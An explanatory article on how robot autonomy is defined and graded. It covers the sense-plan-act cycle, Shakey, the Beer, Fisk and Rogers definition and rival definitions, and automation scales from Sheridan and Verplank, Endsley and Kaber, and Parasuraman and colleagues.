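# Levels of Robot Autonomy: The Sense, Plan and Act Definition and How It Is Used to Classify Systems

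## Robots, automation and the sense-plan-act cycle

Robot autonomy is the extent to which a robot can work without human direction. The operator of a bomb-disposal robot steers its every movement from a safe distance, while a delivery robot takes an order and then drives a long stretch on its own. Engineers compare such machines using levels of autonomy, which are named steps on a scale from full human control to none. Most robots fall between these two extremes. There are scales for cars, ships and surgical robots, as well as for robots in general. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, use these scales to work out what each level leaves for the person to do.

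A common way to build a scale of robot autonomy is to split the robot's work into three functions. Sensing gathers information about the robot and its surroundings, planning chooses what to do, and acting carries out that choice. The robot repeats these steps in what roboticists call the sense-plan-act cycle.

### Robots and other automation

The trade magazine Electronics (1967) reported that Marvin Minsky, who was building a camera-guided arm at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, generally avoided the word "robot" because it sounded like science fiction. Industry now has a standard definition. *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021), from the International Organization for Standardization, defines a robot as a programmed mechanism with actuators (motors or other devices that produce motion) and "a degree of autonomy", which moves about, handles objects or positions them.

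That definition excludes some machines that might seem to be robots. A thermostat measures temperature and switches a boiler on, but it neither travels nor handles anything. A remote-controlled arm handles objects, but ISO classes it as a "robotic device" rather than a robot. This second exclusion seems to conflict with the draft of the next edition, ISO's *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), which defines teleoperation as the remote control of a robot. The two entries are consistent only if the robot could also work alone and a human has temporarily taken over. Scales of autonomy need a broader definition of "robot". *Toward a framework for levels of robot autonomy in human-robot interaction* (Beer, Fisk and Rogers, 2014) starts its scale at teleoperation, so a machine controlled entirely by a human still counts as a robot, at the lowest level.

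Automation, the broader concept, means that a device or system does all or part of a function that a human did or could do. The thermostat is an example, and so is a welding arm in a car factory. The arm is also a robot, and it may well use sensors to correct its motion. *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a Stanford textbook (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026), points out that engineers design the workspace together with the arm and decide in advance how it should respond to the variations they expect. The textbook reserves "autonomy" for machines that have to make decisions during operation because their designers can assume less about the surroundings.

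Three further terms describe how people and machines divide the work.

Teleoperation is the control of a robot by a human at a distance. ISO's examples include bomb disposal, space station assembly, underwater inspection and surgery. In bomb disposal, the operator watches the robot's camera feed, judges how to approach the package and moves a joystick to control the motors, so the work stops if the operator leaves.

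Under supervisory control, a machine does the task while a human monitors it and can override it. For example, a delivery robot's supervisor can give it orders at intervals and leave it alone in between. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots*, an interview study, contrasts this robot with a teleoperated one, which needs its human for the whole task. The length of time a person can safely ignore a robot is its neglect tolerance, a rough measure of autonomy that appears in *Autonomy*, a survey text on human-robot interaction.

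Function allocation is the assignment of each part of a task to the human, the machine or both. For example, when a robot leads exercises in a care home, a therapist might choose its sentences while software chooses its gestures. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, a systematic review, records separately who or what decides the robot's movement, speech, facial expression, lights and display. The review counts a robot as fully autonomous even if people set its goal, such as fetching food, provided that the robot chooses every action it takes to reach that goal.

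### One turn of the cycle

Tong, Ajanovic and Stettinger (2020), in *Overview of Tools Supporting Planning for Automated Driving*, distinguish sensing, planning and acting by their inputs and outputs. A sensing function turns sensor data into a model of the world. A planning function uses that model to produce one or more plans of action. An acting function turns the plan into commands to the actuators. They were writing about cars, but the division applies equally well to drones.

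A quadrotor, a drone with four rotors, is flying at 6 metres per second towards a point on the far side of a wood. A tree stands 12 metres ahead, and the drone will hit it in two seconds unless it changes course.

The cycle starts with measurements. The camera delivers an image as a grid of brightness and colour values, in which the drone has not yet identified any tree. Accelerometers and gyroscopes measure the drone's own acceleration and rotation.

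Software then turns the measurements into a model of the world. A detector marks one patch of the image as a trunk, a tracker follows the patch from frame to frame, and a mapping program places the trunk in three dimensions relative to the drone's estimated position. The model then contains an entry such as "trunk, 40 centimetres wide, 12 metres ahead, slightly left of the line of flight". The planner relies only on this model, so if the mapping program puts the trunk half a metre too far left, even a flawless planner will steer the drone too close to it.

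The planner then takes the model and the goal and produces a trajectory, which is a path with a time attached to each point. One simple method is to generate many candidates, discard those that pass too near the trunk or bend more sharply than the drone can fly, and keep the shortest of the rest. Here the trunk stands slightly to the left, so the chosen trajectory passes it on the right.

The flight controller converts the trajectory into rotor speeds. A quadrotor moves right by tilting right, which it does by spinning its left rotors faster than its right ones. The controller keeps comparing the measured motion with the planned motion and corrects the difference.

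The camera's next image differs from the last one partly because the drone has moved, so the drone's action has changed what it senses. The image may also reveal a branch that the trunk had hidden, or show that a gust has pushed the drone back to the left. The software updates the model, the planner computes a new trajectory, and the rotors change speed again.

In a real drone, these steps run concurrently. Gammelli and colleagues give typical update rates for a quadrotor, which we can apply to the flight towards the tree.

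| Component | Updates per second | Distance flown between updates | Updates before the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object detection | about 30 | 20 cm | 60 |
| Three-dimensional map | about 2 | 3 m | 4 |
| Trajectory planner | about 10 | 60 cm | 20 |
| Flight controller | about 200 | 3 cm | 400 |

The map updates so slowly that the drone covers a quarter of the distance to the trunk between updates, so the planner has to combine an older map with newer output from the detector. Gammelli and colleagues therefore find it more useful to picture the system as a network of components than as a single loop, with each component working at its own pace from the latest data it has.

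The boundaries between the functions are also partly conventional. Tong and colleagues put the world model under sensing and the trajectory under planning. Gammelli and colleagues, who call the cycle See-Think-Act, put the robot's running estimate of its position and surroundings under Think and the trajectory under Act. The same software could be classified either way, but the choice matters to anyone who grades robots by who does the planning. If a person picks the points a drone must pass through and software draws the curve between them, the software does some of the planning under the first scheme and arguably none of it under the second.

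### Shakey and the arrangement of the three functions

The scheme goes back to Shakey, a wheeled robot that Charles Rosen, Nils Nilsson and their colleagues developed at the Stanford Research Institute in California between 1966 and 1972. In December 1965 they proposed machines that could carry out reconnaissance, in a document that the robot-history site Cyberneticzoo reprints in *1967 – "Shakey"*. The proposal's list of desired abilities includes the three functions of perceiving the environment, building internal models of it, and controlling the machine's own actions to complete a mission while the environment changes. The project's first report, reprinted in Nilsson's *Shakey the Robot* (1984), set the aim of building an automaton that could "function independently in realistic environments".

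Shakey sensed its surroundings with a television camera, an optical range finder and whisker-like touch sensors. Its world model consisted largely of logical statements, such as that a certain door was open or that a certain box was in a certain room (Kuipers, Feigenbaum and colleagues, 2017, *Shakey*). A planning program named STRIPS combined ready-made actions, such as going through a doorway, into a sequence that would reach the goal. Another program, PLANEX, ran the sequence, checked the results and replanned when something had gone wrong. In a task photographed in October 1969, Shakey was ordered to push a box off a platform. It had no arm and could not reach the box from the floor, so it found a ramp, pushed it against the platform, rolled up it and pushed the box off.

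Shakey acted independently, but it depended on rooms that its builders had simplified for it, much as the welding arm depends on its factory. The team painted the blocks so that the camera could pick out their edges, and used the dark baseboards to correct the robot's estimate of its own position. Even so, Edward Feigenbaum, a panellist whose talk appears in the collection by Kuipers and colleagues, reckoned that Shakey probably never covered a kilometre in its working life.

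Later roboticists kept the three functions but argued about how to connect them. Murphy (2019), in *Introduction to AI Robotics*, distinguishes three arrangements by how the functions relate and how the robot handles its sensor data. In the hierarchical arrangement, information flows one way, from sensors to world model to plan to motors. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, explains that this often failed because the world could change while the planner was still computing, and because after one step went wrong, the robot carried out the later steps in the wrong place. In the reactive arrangement, which Rodney Brooks made famous in the mid-1980s by rejecting separate planning, many small behaviours connect sensors to motors directly. These robots were quick but stored almost nothing, so when a sonar pulse glanced off a smooth wall and produced no echo, the robot could drive into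 a wall it had detected a moment earlier. The hybrid arrangement combines the two. In Gat's version, three components run at the same time: a fast controller links sensors to motors, a sequencer uses a record of past events to select the controller's next behaviour, and a slow planner works out what lies further ahead.

The drone in the wood is a hybrid in this sense, since its flight controller keeps correcting whether or not the planner has finished. Shakey does not quite fit the hierarchical model either, because PLANEX sent the results of actions back into planning, which a strictly one-way design would not allow. *Autonomy* similarly defends sense-plan-act, arguing that much of the criticism may reflect the limits of early robots. Some newer robots have no separate planner, because engineers train a single neural network to turn camera images into movements. Gammelli and colleagues hold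 that such a robot must still perceive, choose and move to some degree, even without a separate module for each.

Accounts of human decisions describe a similar cycle. In the observe-orient-decide-act loop, from military strategy, a person gathers information, works out what it means, makes a choice, carries it out and then observes again. The first two steps correspond roughly to sensing and building the world model, and the third to planning.

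Because the cycle describes people as well as machines, a person can take over any part of it. A pilot could watch the drone's video and mark the tree, leaving the software to find a way round. The software could instead detect the tree and sound an alarm, leaving the pilot to choose the way round. In a third version, the pilot could set only the destination and leave the rest to the software. The drone gets past the tree each time, and a manufacturer might be tempted to sell all three versions as autonomous, but it is unclear what the word means when the human's part can vary this much.

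## Autonomy defined as an extent

Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) account for this variation by defining robot autonomy as the extent to which a robot can sense its environment, plan based on what it has sensed, and act on its environment to reach a task-specific goal without external control. The goal may come from someone else or from the robot. Under this definition, all three versions of the drone in the wood are autonomous to some extent, and the remaining question is how much of the sensing, planning and acting each one does.

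The same researchers offer a weaker definition of autonomy that applies to people and machines of every kind. It defines autonomy as the extent to which a system can run its own operations without outside control. *Workers expect basic social skills but limited autonomy from future robots* uses this definition. Because the definition leaves out sensing, planning and acting, it gives no way to divide up the work.

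### The definition clause by clause

In *Toward a Psychological Framework for Levels of Robot Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2012), Beer, Fisk and Rogers explained that they chose the word "extent" because autonomy runs along a continuum from none to full, which they divide into ten levels. The definition therefore sets no threshold that a robot must reach to count as autonomous.

The phrase "can sense, plan and act" requires all three functions to concern the robot's surroundings. A robot that replays a recorded movement acts on its environment but does not plan based on it. The word "can" makes autonomy an ability, which is awkward because a drone with a complete autopilot keeps that ability while a pilot flies it by hand. The 2025 ISO draft vocabulary avoids the problem by defining operating modes (manual, automatic, semi-autonomous and autonomous) separately from autonomy. A mode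 describes how much the operator is intervening at the time. Beer, Fisk and Rogers start their scale at teleoperation, so it makes most sense as a grading of the robot in use. On that reading, the hand-flown drone gets a low grade despite its autopilot.

Beer and colleagues define autonomy by what a robot does, which includes acting with the intent of reaching a goal. They set aside the older sense of the term, which Kant connected with free will. *Agents Situated in Environments*, part of an AI textbook, offers a reading of intent that does not seem to require a mind. It treats purpose as an assumption that a modeller may or may not find appropriate. A drug-sniffing dog can sensibly be modelled as having purposes, while another application might treat a dog as part of the scenery. On this account, a thermostat has preferences embedded in it without knowing them. A robot would then have the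 required intent if its designers built it to bring about some states of the world rather than others.

The 2012 definition referred only to "some goal". The 2014 definition, as restated in *A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024), adds words that make a rating apply to a robot at a particular task. For example, a robot vacuum cleaner may be highly autonomous at cleaning the floor but have no autonomy at emptying its dustbin. Under the 2012 wording, someone could still have asked how autonomous it was in general.

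Cristiano Castelfranchi similarly treats autonomy as relative. In his account, as described in *Ethics of Autonomous Collective Decision-Making* (Frasheri, Struhar and colleagues, 2022), an agent that depends on another agent for a task is not autonomous from that agent in that task, though it may be in other tasks.

**Given to or created by the robot.** Earlier writers disagreed about where the goal should come from. Hui-Min Huang (2004), defining the autonomy of unmanned systems, had human operators assign it. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, required an autonomous agent to pursue "its own agenda", though that agenda could consist of goals a designer had built in. Beer and colleagues noticed that setting a goal involves a person, which is hard to reconcile with definitions that allow no human intervention. They accept goals from a person or from the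 robot, and so separate setting a goal from controlling the robot, which means the pilot who gives the drone a destination does not lower its autonomy.

A person who issues enough small goals is controlling the robot, and the definition does not specify where that control begins. "Cross the wood" is clearly a goal. "Pass the trunk on the right" could be a goal or a piece of planning. "Tilt right by ten degrees" is steering, even though the angle is a target for the flight controller.

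In the 2014 definition, "without external control" replaced the 2012 wording, "little or no external control". Since "extent" already allows for partial control, "little" was redundant and made it less clear what counted as full autonomy. A delivery robot that calls for help once a day at a blocked pavement might have counted as fully autonomous under the 2012 wording, but it falls slightly short under the 2014 wording.

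"External" is also broader than "human". Suppose a central computer sends every robot in a warehouse its route. No person intervenes, so the robots meet the condition in the ISO definition, which rules out only human intervention. Under the wording of Beer, Fisk and Rogers, however, a single robot does little of its own planning because its route comes from outside, while the fleet and its computer, taken as one system, do all of it. Anyone rating such a robot therefore has to decide first whether to count the central computer as part of the system being rated.

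### Rival definitions

Beer and colleagues drew on definitions from eight earlier publications and found that none covered every characteristic they thought important. Besides those by Huang and by Franklin and Graesser, the eight included separate publications by the roboticists George Bekey and Sebastian Thrun. The table compares the definitions from these four publications with the 2014 definition and the one in the current ISO standard.

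| Definition | What autonomy consists of | Source of the goal | Degrees? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bekey (2005) | Operating in the real world for extended periods with no external control | Not specified | No |
| Huang (2004) | Sensing, perceiving, analysing, communicating, planning, deciding and acting | Human operators | Not in the definition itself |
| Franklin and Graesser | Sensing and acting over time, in a way that affects what the system senses later | The system or its designers | No |
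| Thrun (2004) | Accommodating variations in the environment | Not specified | Yes |
| Beer, Fisk and Rogers (2014) | Sensing, planning and acting without external control | Anyone | Yes |
| ISO (2021) | Performing intended tasks from current state and sensing, without human intervention | Not specified | Yes, in a note |

Under Bekey's definition, only the drone that does everything itself after receiving its destination could count as autonomous. Many people use the word in much the same way, but the definition gives no way to describe the other two versions, which most robots resemble.

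Thrun instead suggested measuring autonomy by relating how much the environment can vary to the average time between the robot's failures. For example, one robot might carry linen along an empty corridor and another through a crowded ward. If neither needs any help, Beer, Fisk and Rogers would rate them equally at their respective tasks, because their definition measures the robot's share of the work. Thrun would rate the ward robot much higher, because he measures how much disturbance it can cope with. A hospital needs to know the robots' share of the work to decide how many staff to assign to them, and it needs Thrun's measure to decide whether to move the corridor robot to the ward.

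According to a note in the ISO standard, an assessor can evaluate the degree of autonomy by both the quality of the robot's decisions and its independence from humans. The note gives no rule for combining the two, so it does not settle how to rank a robot that decides badly on its own against one that decides well but waits for approval. The note refers to a separate technical report for measures that apply to medical electrical equipment. The draft of the next edition keeps the definition and the note. According to Serbia's standards institute, voting on that draft closed on 1 May 2026.

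The definition of an AI system in the European Union's AI Act (2024) also refers to "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act contains no scale of levels. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, explains the phrase as some degree of independence from human involvement. Here, the purpose is to determine whether a system falls under the law, so it is enough for the system to have some autonomy.

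### The argument for degrees

Three claims support the view that autonomy comes in degrees:

- A task divides into functions, such as sensing, planning and acting.
- A human, a robot or both together can perform each function.
- The human's and the robot's shares differ from one arrangement to another.

If all three hold, the robot's part in a task can be larger or smaller, and if autonomy is the size of that part, it varies too. Beer and colleagues found similar reasoning in research on automation, where the standard definition already covers machines that perform only part of a function.

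The claim that systems automate different shares of their work is the easiest to support. *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics* examines which sensing and actuation capabilities researchers typically automate and which they leave to people, a question that only makes sense if robots can be partly autonomous. *Toward Autonomous Clinics*, a paper on robots in clinical care, recommends reporting autonomy along four dimensions because one label could hide important differences between systems. The dimensions are what the robot can sense, plan or execute; what the AI can recommend, prioritise or explain; how far the workflow can run without continuous input; and who sets goals, approves risky actions and remains accountable.

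The claim that a human could perform each function does not hold for every robot. No pilot could adjust a quadrotor's rotors by hand as fast as its flight controller does. The pilot moves two sticks, and software works out the rotor speeds. The lowest level of the scale, where the human does everything, may therefore not apply to such machines.

"Both together" also covers quite different arrangements. In the semi-autonomous mode of the ISO draft, a person's inputs and a program jointly determine the robot's motion. The person may be able to override the program, for example to steer, or the program may be able to override the person, for example to avoid a collision. The two designs differ in who or what has final control, but a scale that records only "both" would give them the same grade.

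### Robots without a planner

A more serious objection to the claim that a task divides into sensing, planning and acting goes back to Brooks's rejection of separate planning. His robot Herbert had a layered control system. Franklin and Graesser describe each layer as sensing and acting to perform its own task, so they regarded Herbert as several agents in one body. They also cite José Brustoloni's classification, which includes "regulation agents" that respond to each input as it arrives and neither plan nor learn. If nothing in a robot plans, it seems pointless to ask whether the human or the robot does the planning.

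Learned policies, the neural networks that turn camera images into movements, are a newer case of the same problem. To make a robot fold shirts, engineers can record people guiding its arms through the job and train the network on the recordings. Engineers inspecting the network will not find a point where sensing stops and planning starts.

As Gammelli and colleagues note about such networks, a robot can perform a function without a separate module for it. The definition concerns only whether the robot or a person performs the function. If the shirt lies crumpled on the left, the robot's arms reach left. Something selected that movement based on the camera image, and no person did so at the time. In *Autonomous Systems*, Sifakis (2018) similarly argues that autonomy should be associated with functionality, not with particular techniques such as machine learning.

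A robot's autonomy is better judged by whether its movements depend on what it senses while it is working than by whether people wrote its rules. Engineers wrote the rules for Herbert's layers, but they write the rules of planning programs too, so if that counted as external control, no robot would have any autonomy. Herbert's movements depended on what it sensed, whereas a recorded movement runs the same way whatever is in front of the robot.

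This reply seems right that the functions remain identifiable, but it gives less support to the claim that people can assign each function separately. In a robot with a distinct planner, an operator can switch the planner off and type in a route. A network that turns images directly into movements has no place to insert the route, so the operator may have to choose between leaving the robot alone and taking over completely. Engineers can address this by training the network to accept written instructions as well. A person can then choose the next step, such as "fold the left sleeve", and leave the movement to the robot. Internal design therefore matters to autonomy because it limits how people and robots can divide the work.

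### Five functions instead of three

Even if a task does divide into functions, there are other ways to divide it. Sifakis defines autonomy as an agent's capacity to achieve a set of coordinated goals by its own means while adapting to changes in the environment, and he splits this capacity into five:

- perception, which interprets the sensor data
- reflection, which builds and updates a model of the environment
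- goal management, which chooses the most appropriate of the possible goals
- planning, which works out how to achieve the chosen goals
- self-adaptation, which adjusts behaviour through learning and reasoning and can change how the agent manages goals and plans

Perception and reflection together roughly cover what Tong and colleagues call sensing. Sifakis does not list acting separately, although his agents do send commands to actuators. He adds goal management and self-adaptation.

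A system's measured autonomy depends on which list of functions is used. Suppose a hospital delivery robot finds its way, avoids people and carries its load without help, while a nurse decides which delivery is most urgent and a technician adjusts the software whenever the hospital rearranges a ward. Under the 2014 definition, the robot is fully autonomous at delivering because it senses, plans and acts alone. Under Sifakis's division, it falls well short of full autonomy because people still provide goal management and much of the self-adaptation. Sifakis's list also leaves out acting, which matters for a satellite navigation system with a human driver. The driver's steering counts heavily on a sense-plan-act scale but is not a separate item on Sifakis's.

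Some lists are longer, such as the nine capabilities that Aguado and colleagues report from a review of cognitive architectures, which are general designs for artificial minds. The nine include communication with other agents, prediction, and learning from past performance. The argument that autonomy comes in degrees holds whichever list is used, because it requires only that the task be divided into functions. But a system's grade depends on the list, so "highly autonomous" means little until the speaker says which functions count.

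Classifying systems by who performs each function also does not guarantee a single ranking. With three functions and three possible performers for each (human, robot or both), there are 27 combinations. Some pairs are easy to rank. For example, a drone that senses, plans and acts alone does more than one that only senses and acts. But one version of the drone left sensing to the pilot and planning to the software, and another did the reverse, so neither does everything the other does. Sifakis claims only that his model gives a partial order, in which some pairs have no ranking, and only for agents pursuing identical goals. Ranking all 27 combinations would also require deciding which functions count for more.

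### Four hard cases

A simple thermostat switches the heating on when the room reaches a minimum temperature and off when it reaches a maximum. Franklin and Graesser accept that it satisfies their definition of an autonomous agent, and place it at the low end. Sifakis classes it as automated but not autonomous, because it follows an explicit controller for a fixed set of goals and its temperature readings need no interpretation. The 2014 definition does not strictly apply, since a thermostat is not a robot. If we applied it anyway, the thermostat would count as fully autonomous at keeping the room warm, because it measures the temperature, selects "on" or "off" and operates the switch, all without help.

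The thermostat gets a high grade because the definition measures the share of a task that a machine does, and a very simple machine can do all of an easy enough task. This looks absurd only if a high grade is supposed to indicate an impressive machine. Excluding the thermostat requires an added condition about difficulty, which Sifakis in effect includes.

Suppose a robot arm in a fenced factory cell repeats a welding path that a programmer taught it. Sensors measure its joint angles and the controller corrects small errors, but no sensor observes the car body. The arm runs all shift without anyone touching it, so by the weaker definition of Beer, Fisk and Rogers it is highly autonomous. By their fuller definition it does little more than act, because it does not sense its environment and the programmer chose the path in advance. If a car body arrives 10 centimetres out of place, the arm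 welds in the wrong place. The fence keeps people out of the arm's way, which partly makes up for the missing sensing.

The ISO wording is slightly broader, because it mentions "current state" as well as sensing, and the joint angles are part of that state. ISO has reason to use broader wording, since its definition of a robot requires a degree of autonomy and its vocabulary includes industrial robots. If the factory adds a camera to locate each car body and software to shift the path accordingly, the arm takes over the sensing and some of the planning. When every car body arrives in exactly the right place, an observer would see no difference between the arm with these additions and the arm without them.

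A robot might drive around an empty hall, turning away from the walls, without having been given a task. It would sense, choose a direction and move without help, but the 2014 definition would give it no rating because a rating requires a task. Under the 2012 wording, avoiding the walls might have counted as a goal. Franklin and Graesser are more permissive. They describe Sumpy, a program that maintains computer files, and count the part that wanders through the file system as an agent with its own simple agenda.

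If a security firm then decides that the robot is patrolling the hall, the robot becomes highly autonomous at patrolling without any change to its hardware or software. This odd result follows from treating a robot's purpose as an assumption made by whoever describes it. It is also a practical reason to name the task before grading the robot's autonomy.

Suppose one household robot detects crumbs and starts sweeping, while another sweeps the same floor in the same way because its owner asked it to. Under the 2014 definition, the two are equally autonomous at sweeping, because it doesn't matter where the goal came from. Under Sifakis's division, the robot that started by itself ranks higher because it also managed its goals. If its owner had sent that robot to fetch medicine and it stopped to sweep on the way, it would still be fully autonomous at sweeping, even though it failed at the job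 it was given.

### Managing alone and choosing goals

The single word "autonomy" does not capture how the sweeping robots differ. Frasheri and colleagues, following earlier work by Johnson and colleagues, distinguish self-sufficiency, the capability to perform a task without outside help, from self-directedness, the capability to choose one's own goals.

A robot can be self-sufficient without being very self-directed, and the reverse is also possible. The drone that flies through the wood to its pilot's destination is self-sufficient but not self-directed. A robot that chooses which rocks to examine, but needs an operator to free it whenever its wheels sink into sand, is self-directed but only partly self-sufficient. Buyers often want much of one quality and little of the other. A hospital may want a delivery robot that can use the lifts without help, but not want it to decide what to deliver.

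The 2014 definition measures self-sufficiency, because the robot's goal can come from any source. Other schemes reserve the highest grade for self-directedness, which causes confusion over names. In a framework for assigning accountability that Frasheri and colleagues describe, Thekkilakattil and Dodig-Crnkovic call a system semi-autonomous if it carries out a predetermined task and autonomous only if it can choose its goals. A robot that fetches food on request and handles every step itself is therefore semi-autonomous in their framework but fully autonomous under the 2014 definition. The ISO draft uses "semi-autonomous" for a mode in which a person and a program determine the motion at the same time, so the term doesn't apply to the food robot, which nobody steers. A manufacturer who describes a robot as semi-autonomous could mean that people choose its goals or that they share its steering,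 and a buyer would need different staff in each case.

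## Earlier scales of automation: who decides, and which function is automated

Automation researchers had already addressed some of this confusion. Beer and colleagues reviewed work on human-robot interaction for their 2012 report, found that it treated autonomy inconsistently, and took models of automation as a guide. Those models cover both who has authority over a decision and which parts of the task the machine performs, while a word like "semi-autonomous" does not distinguish between the two.

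In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts, writing about air traffic control, listed what people and machines each do better. People were better at inductive reasoning and judgement, for example, and machines at responding quickly and applying great force smoothly. Sheridan (2014), in *Automation as alien*, considers the list well out of date, because sensors and computers now outdo people at many of the things Fitts listed as human strengths. Such a list also encourages designers to assign each function entirely to a person or entirely to a machine. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank (1978) proposed levels of automation in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* to counter the common view that a system was either automated or not.

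### Undersea arms

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) on remotely controlled underwater vehicles that search for objects, recover them and handle them with mechanical arms. The US Office of Naval Research sponsored Sheridan's research on supervisory control, and the Naval Ocean Systems Center, a Navy laboratory, developed an arm for a free-swimming submersible.

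Divers were reaching the depths at which they could no longer work safely, and many undersea jobs differed too much each time for a fixed program to do them. Remote control was difficult too. Muddy water hid the work from the cameras, and the operator of a vehicle without a cable might have only slow-scan video or sonar images to steer by. Verplank's *Display Aids for Remote Control of Untethered Undersea Vehicles* proposed adding a computed prediction to those images. In his simulations, this let operators steer well in conditions that otherwise made control practically impossible.

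A robot that worked alone would have avoided these problems, but Sheridan and Verplank thought that nobody yet had one or knew how to build one. They suggested levels of automation as a way to get some of the benefits of autonomy without a fully autonomous machine, according to *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011).

SUPERMAN, an arm control system that T. L. Brooks was building for his thesis at the same laboratory, was one such compromise. To remove a nut from a bolt, the operator first guided the arm to the nut and pressed a button to record the position. The computer then closed the jaws, gave the nut half a turn and pulled. If the resistance exceeded a set level, the nut was still on the thread, so the computer moved the arm back, opened the jaws and started again. Otherwise, the nut was free and the routine ended. The operator could halt the arm with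 a stop button or take over by pulling on the control stick.

The operator decided which nut to remove, but the computer decided after each half turn whether to make another. Assigning a single level to the whole job would hide this difference. Sheridan and Verplank avoided this problem by using their table's title to limit it to "a single elemental decisive step".

### Authority over one decision

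The original table ran to three pages. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gave a much shorter version, and later writers usually reproduce something like it. The middle column below follows that version, and the last column states what each level leaves to the human.

| Level | What the computer does | What the human can do |
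|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Makes every decision and takes every action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Chooses among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the alternatives to a few | Chooses among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Accepts it or does something else |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the human approves | Approves or refuses |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Vetoes in time or lets it happen |
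| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | Learns what happened |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only if asked | Asks what happened |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if it decides to | Learns what the computer chooses to report |
| 10 | Decides everything and acts, ignoring the human | Nothing |

At levels 2 to 4, the computer suggests what to do and the human decides. The human's authority still shrinks as the level rises, because a person who is shown only three of twenty options cannot choose any of the other seventeen without finding it independently.

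Moving from level 5 to level 6 changes what happens when the operator does nothing. Suppose the computer in an undersea vehicle proposes to cut a cable while its operator is looking elsewhere. At level 5 the computer waits for approval and leaves the cable alone, while at level 6 it cuts the cable when the time for a veto runs out. The plan and the tool are the same in both cases, so the two levels differ only in the computer's authority to act.

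From level 7 upwards, the human has no say in the decision, and the levels differ mainly in what the human is told. Two vehicles could cut the same cable in the same way, but one would be at level 7 if it always reports the cut, and the other at level 9 if it reports the cut only when its program determines that it should. Under the 2014 definition of robot autonomy, both would get the same grade, because reporting to a human is not part of sensing, planning or acting.

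The scale does not cover sensing. If software finds the cable in muddy water, marks it on the operator's screen and leaves the rest to the operator, the decision is arguably still at level 1, as it would be with no software. When he tried to classify real aviation systems in *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save (2014) similarly found that the scale essentially concerned the choice of decisions and actions, and needed considerable adaptation before it worked for anything else.

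The original table had more detail, with the human's and the computer's functions in separate columns and arrows between them. The functions were requesting options, getting options, selecting an action, approving it, starting it and telling the human about it. Johnson and colleagues class getting, selecting and starting as work on the task itself, and requesting, approving and telling as a simple form of teamwork. They also point out that the list has no "stop" function, even though level 6 depends on the human having time to stop the action.

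Sheridan changed the number of levels between versions. His 2014 version has nine, because he dropped the level at which the computer decides whether to inform the human. At its level 3, the computer ranks the alternatives instead of narrowing them down. He used this version to argue that keeping pilots and air traffic controllers "in the loop" is a choice among levels rather than a yes-or-no matter. Johnson and colleagues quote his remark that people had taken the published levels "more seriously than were expected".

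### Who performs each function

The short version of the scale leaves it unclear who carries out the action at levels 2 to 4. An operator who accepts a suggestion might press a button and let the computer do the rest, or do everything by hand.

Mica Endsley and David Kaber (1999), in *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload in a dynamic control task*, separated choosing an action from carrying it out. They divided a task into four functions:

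- monitoring, which means reading displays to find out the state of the system
- generating, which means working out options for reaching the goal
- selecting, which means deciding on one of those options
- implementing, which means carrying it out

The human, the computer or both can perform each function, which allows 81 combinations. Endsley and Kaber picked ten and named them.

| Level | Monitoring | Generating | Selecting | Implementing |
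|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Manual control | Human | Human | Human | Human |
| 2. Action support | Both | Human | Human | Both |
| 3. Batch processing | Both | Human | Human | Computer |
| 4. Shared control | Both | Both | Human | Both |
| 5. Decision support | Both | Both | Human | Computer |
| 6. Blended decision making | Both | Both | Both | Computer |
| 7. Rigid system | Both | Computer | Human | Computer |
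| 8. Automated decision making | Both | Both | Computer | Computer |
| 9. Supervisory control | Both | Computer | Computer | Computer |
| 10. Full automation | Computer | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A remote arm that copies the movements of its operator's hand is an example of action support. Cruise control is an example of batch processing, since the driver chooses the speed and the car holds it. In robotics, "shared control" covers any arrangement in which human and robot both contribute to planning or acting. Endsley and Kaber use the term more narrowly, and in their version the human still makes every selection.

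The computer's share of each function does not always increase from one level to the next. Between levels 6 and 7, the computer takes over all of the generating but loses its part in selecting. At level 7 the operator makes the final choice but cannot add options to the computer's list. Endsley and Kaber therefore rank a computer that controls the list above one that shares the choice. One argument for this order is Johnson and colleagues' suggestion that a machine that filters the options may hold the real power if the human has no other way of knowing what they are. Moving to level 8, however, gives the choice to the computer but lets the human contribute options again.

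This scheme also records less about permission than Sheridan and Verplank's. At level 6 the computer can act on its own selection if the human consents, and at level 9 the human can step in and choose something else, but the four columns don't show either rule. They also don't show what the computer has to report.

### Four stages, each with its own degree

Endsley and Kaber still gave each system a single level of automation, while Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens gave each system four, one for each stage in a simple model of how people process information.

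Information acquisition means gathering and registering data. At a low degree of automation, a machine might point a camera where the operator wants it. At a higher degree, it might highlight some of the incoming data or filter out the rest.

Information analysis means drawing conclusions, including predictions, from the data. Verplank's undersea display automated part of this stage, because the computer supplied a prediction while the operator steered.

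Decision selection is the choice among possible actions. The ten levels of 1978 apply most directly to this stage.

At the action implementation stage, a machine carries out the chosen action in place of a person's hand or voice. A photocopier that sorts and staples pages automates more of this stage than one that leaves them in a loose pile, although the user makes the same decision with both.

With four separate degrees, two systems can each be ahead of the other in a different respect. In the systems Save examined, automation for air traffic controllers mostly gathered and analysed information, for example by tracking aircraft on several radars or predicting conflicts. Automation for pilots mostly carried out actions, such as following a programmed route or braking after landing. Some people in aviation regard aircraft as more automated than air traffic control, which Save found only partly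 true. He suggests that people tend to count only the replacement of a human action as "real" automation, which makes the cockpit look further ahead than it is.

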